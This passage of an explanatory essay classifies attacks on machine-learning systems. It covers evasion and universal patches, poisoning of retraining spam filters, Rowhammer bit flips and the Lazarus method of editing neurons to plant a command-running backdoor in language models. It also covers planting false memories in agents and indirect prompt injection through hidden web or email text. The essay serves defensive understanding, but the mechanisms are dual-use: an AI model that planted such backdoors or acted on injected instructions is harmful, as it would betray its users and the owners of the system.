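An attack's class can depend on who carries it out. Suppose a second spammer, who had no part in the poisoning, finds the code word by sending test messages and starts using it. This is evasion, because the second spammer only crafted an input and changed no weights. If the spammer who planted the code word sent the same message, it would complete a poisoning attack. Classification should therefore start with whether the attacker sending the message changed the weights.

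When the victim supplies the trigger, as with Hu and colleagues' file path, nobody crafts an input, so there is nothing to call evasion.

### One perturbation for many inputs

Some evasion attacks, like adversarial programs, use a single addition that works on many inputs. In 2017 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published a method for finding universal perturbations, each of which makes a network misclassify most of the images it is added to. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the method improves one perturbation step by step over a sample of images, and that the result also works on networks of other designs.

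Later that year Brown and colleagues dropped the requirement that the change be faint. They printed a patch that made a classifier label a banana as a toaster. The patch was designed to work in many different scenes, so an attacker could print it without knowing what else would be in the image.

The calculations are closely related:

universal perturbation: maximise Σ ℓ(f(xi + δ; w*), yi)

patch: minimise Σ ℓ(f(xi with the patch; w*), t)

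adversarial program: minimise Σ ℓ(f(zi with the program; w*), ti)

In the second line, t is a single label, such as "toaster", used for every picture. In the third, ti is the label that stands for the right answer to the i-th example of the attacker's task. A perfect toaster patch gives the same output whatever else is in the picture, while a program for counting squares works only if the output changes with the number of squares.

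In the two-feature spam filter, adding five meeting words to every message lowers every score by 40, so typical spam at (4, 0) falls from 32 to −8 and gets through. A universal perturbation needs only a constant shift like this. Reprogramming needs more, and a program can only shift a linear model's scores by a constant. Linear models therefore resist reprogramming but not universal perturbations.

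Universal perturbations and patches are therefore evasion. But the toaster patch also satisfies the 2018 definition of reprogramming by Elsayed and colleagues. That definition puts no condition on the new function g, so g(z) can be "toaster" for every input z. The definition should require that g varies with z and that the attacker wants to know g's values.

A perturbation that made a classifier call every cat a dog and every dog a cat would be harder to categorize, because the output still varies with the picture. It is evasion if the attacker wants the classifier's owner to act on the swapped labels. An attacker who wanted to sort cats from dogs for their own purposes would have no reason to swap the labels.

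Vassilev and colleagues class universal perturbations as "functional attacks", meaning attacks optimised for a set of data rather than for each data point. The category also includes adversarial programs and some backdoor triggers, so it describes how an attacker prepares an attack rather than what the attack is for. In one practical example, attackers used strings to get malicious files past the antivirus product Cylance. Vassilev and colleagues call this a universal evasion attack because the attacker does not need a new change for each file.

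A patch also resembles a backdoor trigger that nobody planted. Defenders reconstruct triggers with nearly the same calculation used to design a patch, so a pattern found this way may be a planted trigger or a weakness that arose from untampered training. The model's owner would want to fix either, but deleting suspicious training examples will help only if somebody planted them.

### Systems that learn from use

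Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal's malware classifier were already in use when attackers tried to poison them. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as an attack on the training stage, but these systems continued training while in use, so whether an attack came before or after deployment does not determine its class.

An attack's class depends on how the system uses the input. A message can evade a system that classifies it and poison one that trains on it. Writers on spam in the early 2000s called both "Bayesian poisoning", although padding a message with innocent words doesn't change a filter that never learns from that message.

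A single message can do both. Suppose the two-feature filter retrains every week, and counts every delivered message as legitimate unless somebody complains. The spammer adds three meeting words to (3, 1) and sends ten copies of the result, (3, 4). Each scores −8 and gets through, which is evasion. When the filter retrains, these ten messages join the ten honest ones, and the legitimate mean moves from (0, 4) to (1.5, 4). The score becomes

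5x1 − 8x2 + 2.25

The spammer now needs to add only two words, because (3, 3) scores −6.75. After ten copies of (3, 3) and another round of retraining, one word is enough, so each successful evasion has made the next one easier.

The outcome depends on how recipients label the first ten messages. If they mark them as spam, the messages join the spam examples and move the spam mean from (4, 0) to (3.5, 2). The score becomes 7x1 − 4x2 − 0.25, which is 4.75 for (3, 4), so the filter blocks it. Similarly, Lowd and Meek found in 2005 that retraining defeated their good-word attacks even when the retraining data included poisoned messages.

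Reliable labels are harder to get in other systems. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors that watch for attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent sensor readings because normal readings drift over time. An attacker can imitate a corrupted sensor's signals during retraining, so that the detector learns to accept them as normal and misses the real attack later.

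Some models adapt at the moment of use. One method recalculates the averages in a network's batch normalisation layers from each incoming batch of images. If nine ordinary images produce signals that average 0 at some point in the network, and an attacker's image produces a signal of 20, the batch average becomes 2. An ordinary image with a signal of 1 is then below average instead of above it, which may change the model's answer for that image.

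This attack changes the model's outputs for other people's inputs by altering averages inside the model that training normally sets, so it is closer to poisoning than to evasion. But the damage lasts for only one batch if the model recalculates the averages for every batch, and it fades gradually if the model keeps a running average.

### Adversarial examples as training data

The ten padded messages were adversarial examples against the original spam filter. Adding them to the spam examples with correct labels helped the new filter catch padded spam but made it worse at handling legitimate mail. A legitimate message with two prize words and three meeting words, (2, 3), scored −8 under the original rule and got through. Under the new rule, it scores 1.75 and the filter blocks it.

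In 2021 Fowl and colleagues used the same idea deliberately against image classifiers. They crafted adversarial examples against one trained network, kept each picture's original label, and trained a new network on the altered pictures. The new network failed on ordinary photographs. The attack was more effective than earlier methods designed for poisoning.

Adversarial examples can work as poison because of non-robust features, the faint patterns that networks rely on and people do not see. If someone perturbs a picture of a dog until a network labels it "cat", the picture then contains patterns typical of cats. A new network trained on such pictures with the label "dog" learns to associate cat patterns with dogs, and then gets real cats wrong. Fowl and colleagues also tried giving each picture the wrong label that the first network had assigned, and found these pictures useful for training,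 as Ilyas and colleagues had with their own mislabelled pictures.

The attack is clean-label poisoning, because it changes the victim's weights and every label is correct by human standards. It resembles evasion only because the attacker uses an evasion method to make the poison. The network used to craft the adversarial examples keeps its weights, but it is not the victim.

"Adversarial example" is therefore best defined as an input altered to make some model err, regardless of its use. An attacker can send it to a finished model or slip it into a training set, and a developer can use it for adversarial training. Fowl and colleagues proposed that the owner of a photo collection could publish the pictures in this form, so that people can enjoy them but nobody can train a good classifier on them. The poisoner would then be the rightful owner of the data, and the victim would be whoever copied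 it.

### Weights altered without training

An attacker who can change a network's weights directly doesn't need to corrupt any training data. Computers store each weight as bits. In the common 32-bit format, a weight of 0.5 has the number 126 in its exponent field, which stands for 2^(126 − 127). Flipping the field's leading bit from 0 to 1 adds 128 to that number, and the weight becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. A weight that large can dominate the network's calculation. In earlier simulations described in *GPUHammer* (2025), one flip of this kind could reduce a network's accuracy by up to 99%, and almost half of the weights were vulnerable.

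Attackers can cause such flips with Rowhammer, which accesses rows of memory cells so often that the electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring rows. The attacker needs to run a program on the same machine as the model, but the program needs no special privileges. *GPUHammer* demonstrated the attack on the memory of an A6000 graphics processor, where the flipped bits significantly reduced the accuracy of stored networks.

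Bit flips can also install a backdoor. *BridgeHammer* (2026) cites work in which a single flip was enough in some models. In practice, attackers can't flip any bit they choose, because only certain cells in a given memory chip will flip, and unwanted flips may occur alongside the intended one. *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that earlier designs did not fully account for these unwanted flips, which can make the backdoor less reliable and reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

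The attacker inserts these backdoors into the weights during inference, after training has finished without interference. The file on disk is unchanged, so its checksum still matches. Reloading the file removes the backdoor, at least until the attacker repeats the flips.

An attacker can instead tamper with a checkpoint, the file in which developers save a model's weights. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, describe a method called Lazarus that edits fewer than ten neurons in a language model. It starts with dormant neurons in the final feed-forward layer, whose removal would hardly change the model's predictions. Each one multiplies two numbers to decide how strongly to respond to the current internal state h:

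a(h) = silu(g·h) × (u·h)

Here g and u are lists of weights, and silu(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). This function is close to zero when z is a large negative number (silu(−10) is about −0.0005) and close to z when z is a large positive one (silu(10) is about 10). Lazarus sets g so that g·h is strongly negative on ordinary text and positive when the trigger is present. Another set of weights determines which token the neuron promotes when it activates. A seven-token command takes about seven neurons, one for each token.

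Editing seven neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model built for terminal work made it produce the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of tests with the trigger and in none of the ordinary tests. Fitting the edit took only 23 example sessions. The method was less reliable on a 27-billion-parameter model, where editing six neurons worked 51.0% of the time with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. As in Hu and colleagues' attack on pretraining data, the command only has to download and run a script, so the behaviour alone does not show whether an attacker poisoned the data or edited the neurons.

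Zeng, Severi and colleagues say that Lazarus works "without model training", but its stronger version refines the edited weights with a few hundred gradient steps on example sessions, which could reasonably count as a very small amount of training. Lazarus differs more clearly from data poisoning in that the attacker calculates the bad weights and writes them into the file, whereas in data poisoning the developer's own training program produces them.

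Researchers disagree about what to call this. Wu and colleagues treat "weight attacks", which include editing parameters and flipping bits, as a class separate from backdoor attacks. Their definition requires the altered model to keep answering most inputs correctly, so it excludes the general damage that *GPUHammer* demonstrated. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, use "poisoned" for both datasets and model checkpoints. The title of the Lazarus paper calls the edit "reprogramming", but the edit changes the weights, which a reprogramming attack by definition does not.

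Vassilev and colleagues call such edits model poisoning, but their definitions are slightly inconsistent. Their glossary places all poisoning in the training stage, while their main text describes model poisoning as an attempt to "directly modify the trained ML model". The second description is better because it covers a checkpoint altered after training. They also describe architectural backdoors, in which an attacker changes the network's structure. In the notation f(x; w), this attack alters f, so checking only whether the weights changed would miss it.

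The simplest solution is to keep "poisoning" for corrupted training and call direct edits "weight tampering". The two need different remedies, since cleaning the training data does not repair an edited checkpoint. Comparing the checkpoint with a trusted original can expose the edit immediately, but detection is harder without one. A detector built by an AI agent flagged 91.4% of the checkpoints edited with Lazarus, but also 9.7% of clean ones. If one checkpoint in a thousand were tampered with, fewer than 1% of those flagged would be tampered ones.

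Weight tampering can also give a model a new function, which the earlier table doesn't cover. Vassilev and colleagues describe "fine-tuning circumvention", in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals. People who do this to a downloaded model want useful answers that the developer tried to prevent, rather than errors.

### Retrieval stores and agent memory

Many language-model systems look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a store of text M for passages relevant to a question q, adds them to the question, and sends everything to the model:

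answer = f(q + R(q, M); w*)

R(q, M) stands for the retrieved passages. An attacker who gets a false document into M can alter the answer without changing the weights or the user's question. Vassilev and colleagues call this knowledge base poisoning. They cite Phantom, a method that needs only one document to make the model serve several of the attacker's goals.

Some AI agents also save facts in their own store for later tasks. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption that contains text hidden from human readers. The text names "ABC Travel Support" as the official emergency booking provider, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the company.

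An attacker may be able to plant such memories just by using the system normally. In tests of the MINJA method on three models, including GPT-4o-mini, ordinary-looking queries got false records into memory more than 95% of the time and changed later answers more than 70% of the time. TechRadar reports that a January 2026 paper called the test conditions idealised, so the rates may be lower in real products.

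These attacks don't change the model's weights, so by that test they are attacks on the input. The model receives a misleading passage and gives a bad answer, just as it would if the attacker had put the passage in the question. But they also have most of the practical features of poisoning. The attacker acts once and can then leave, and the harm comes later, when someone asks an honest question. If many people share the store, all of them may be affected.

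Developers use retrieval for some of the same purposes as training. Vassilev and colleagues note that it allows developers to modify a model's internal knowledge without retraining it, though "internal" is not quite the right word for text in a separate database. For example, a company that wants its assistant to know a new refund policy can retrain the model or add a document. An attacker can try to make the assistant get the policy wrong by tampering with its training or by adding a false document.

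However, someone can read a stored memory, see that it is false and delete it, which nobody can do with a single belief spread across billions of weights. Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source, a risk score and a record of whether the user confirmed it. Phrases such as "from now on" and unfamiliar companies or web addresses would raise the score. If a new memory contradicted an old one, the system would ask the user before accepting it. A false memory that contradicts no earlier one could still get through, particularly if the attacker knows which phrases to avoid.

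### Indirect prompt injection

The false travel memory was written as a fact, but attackers can also hide instructions in a web page, email or document that a model reads while working for somebody else. This is called indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions.

Both attacks work because a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare them to SQL injection, which exploits the same weakness in databases. A person who asks an assistant to summarise a web page intends the page as data, but the model may act on a sentence in it phrased as an order.

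Taxonomies disagree about where prompt injection belongs. Vassilev and colleagues make evasion a main class of attack on predictive models, but their index for generative models lists direct and indirect prompt injection instead. They put indirect injection under availability, integrity and privacy, because it can slow a system down, corrupt its answers or leak its data. They also classify knowledge base poisoning under indirect injection. The separation is incomplete, because their evasion section includes an attack that fits their glossary's definition of a jailbreak, in which users draw a forbidden word in ASCII art to get a harmful answer from a chatbot.

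In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish training-time poisoning, inference-time evasion and deployment-time abuse. They then order attacks on generative systems by the attacker's access, the victim system's autonomy and how widely the harm spreads. The order is direct injection, jailbreaking, indirect injection, and then attacks on single agents and groups of agents. They acknowledge that these levels partly overlap and can occur together. In their view, indirect injection arises from connecting models to outside data and tools, so defences designed for a model that only turns inputs into outputs do not carry over easily.

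Zeng, Severi and colleagues emphasize that prompt injection does not change the model's weights. A defender who controls the text that reaches the model can try to filter out the injected instructions. With a backdoor in the weights, the text may contain no malicious instructions to filter out.

These schemes classify attacks by different criteria, and "prompt injection" mainly names the route an attack takes. Hidden text that makes a model summarise a document falsely meets the definition of evasion, because the weights are unchanged and the output is wrong by the owner's standard. So does hidden text that makes an email assistant forward private messages to a stranger, which is a serious error by both the owner's and the user's standards.

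Hijacking the email assistant differs from getting a photograph classifier to count squares, because the assistant could already forward email and would have done so if the user had asked. The attacker supplied an instruction without the authority to give one. As with Chipotle's support bot, the model's abilities are unchanged. The attack can look like reprogramming because the assistant does the attacker's task instead of the user's, and Vassilev and colleagues describe agent hijacking in roughly those terms.

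Security teams still have good reason to treat prompt injection as a separate class, because training a model to withstand faint pixel changes does little to stop it from following a readable instruction in an email. Designers can reduce the harm by restricting what an agent may do after it reads untrusted text, even if the model remains easy to fool.

Injection can also be the first step of a longer attack. If an agent follows hidden text and saves a false fact or a standing instruction, the injection ends when the agent finishes reading, but the saved entry stays in its memory. The attack then involves both injection and memory poisoning, so neither label alone covers all of it.

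### Weights or persistent state

For systems with memory, the first of the two questions works better if it asks about persistent state. This means everything that an attack can change now and that can affect the system's response to a later input. If s is that state, each use of the system can be written as

(output, s′) = F(x, s)

where s′ is the state it leaves behind. The new question is whether, after the attacker has gone, some honest input would get a different output because of the attack. In a classifier that keeps no records and does not learn from use, the state is just the model itself, so the answer is the same as before. In an agent, it also includes saved memories and retrieval stores.

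In a spam filter that retrains every Friday, the state includes the messages saved for retraining. If a spammer's poisoned messages arrive on Monday, the weights are still unchanged on Tuesday, but the filter will learn the wrong rule on Friday unless its owner deletes those messages first. A test of the weights alone would not detect the attack before the retraining.

How long a change lasts depends on where it is:

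| What the attacker changes | Whom it can affect | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| one input | whoever relies on that answer | nothing to remove |
| the text of one conversation | the user, for the rest of the conversation | starting a new conversation |
| an agent's memory or a retrieval store | anyone whose request retrieves the text | deleting the text |
| weights loaded in a machine's memory | everyone using that running copy | reloading the saved weights |
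| saved weights | everyone using any copy of them | replacing them with clean ones |

The second row shows that persistence is a matter of degree. An instruction near the start of a long conversation can influence hundreds of later answers, and an agent may work on one task for days. It seems reasonable to classify a change as persistent if it outlasts the session in which the attacker made it. This is a convention, and someone investigating an attack on a long-running agent might sensibly count a change as persistent sooner.

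"Persistent state" could also cover too much. Suppose a spam filter delivers all mail from addresses on an approved list, and a spammer gets an address added to that list. The change persists, but the filter's model never processes those messages, so this is an ordinary security failure. The definition should include only state that affects what the model computes, namely its weights, its structure, or data the system feeds into it.

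With that limit, evasion and reprogramming succeed without changing persistent state, and they differ in what the attacker wants from the output. Poisoning in the broad sense changes persistent state. Its definition should no longer require a "training stage", because Tay and the retrained spam filters had no separate training period.

The broad sense of "poisoned" is too vague to use alone, though, because it could mean a corrupted dataset, an edited checkpoint or one false sentence in a database. Whoever reports an attack should say which of these the attacker changed. "Weights" remains the better term for describing a model and for deciding whether retraining could help, since retraining will not remove the false travel company from the assistant's memory.
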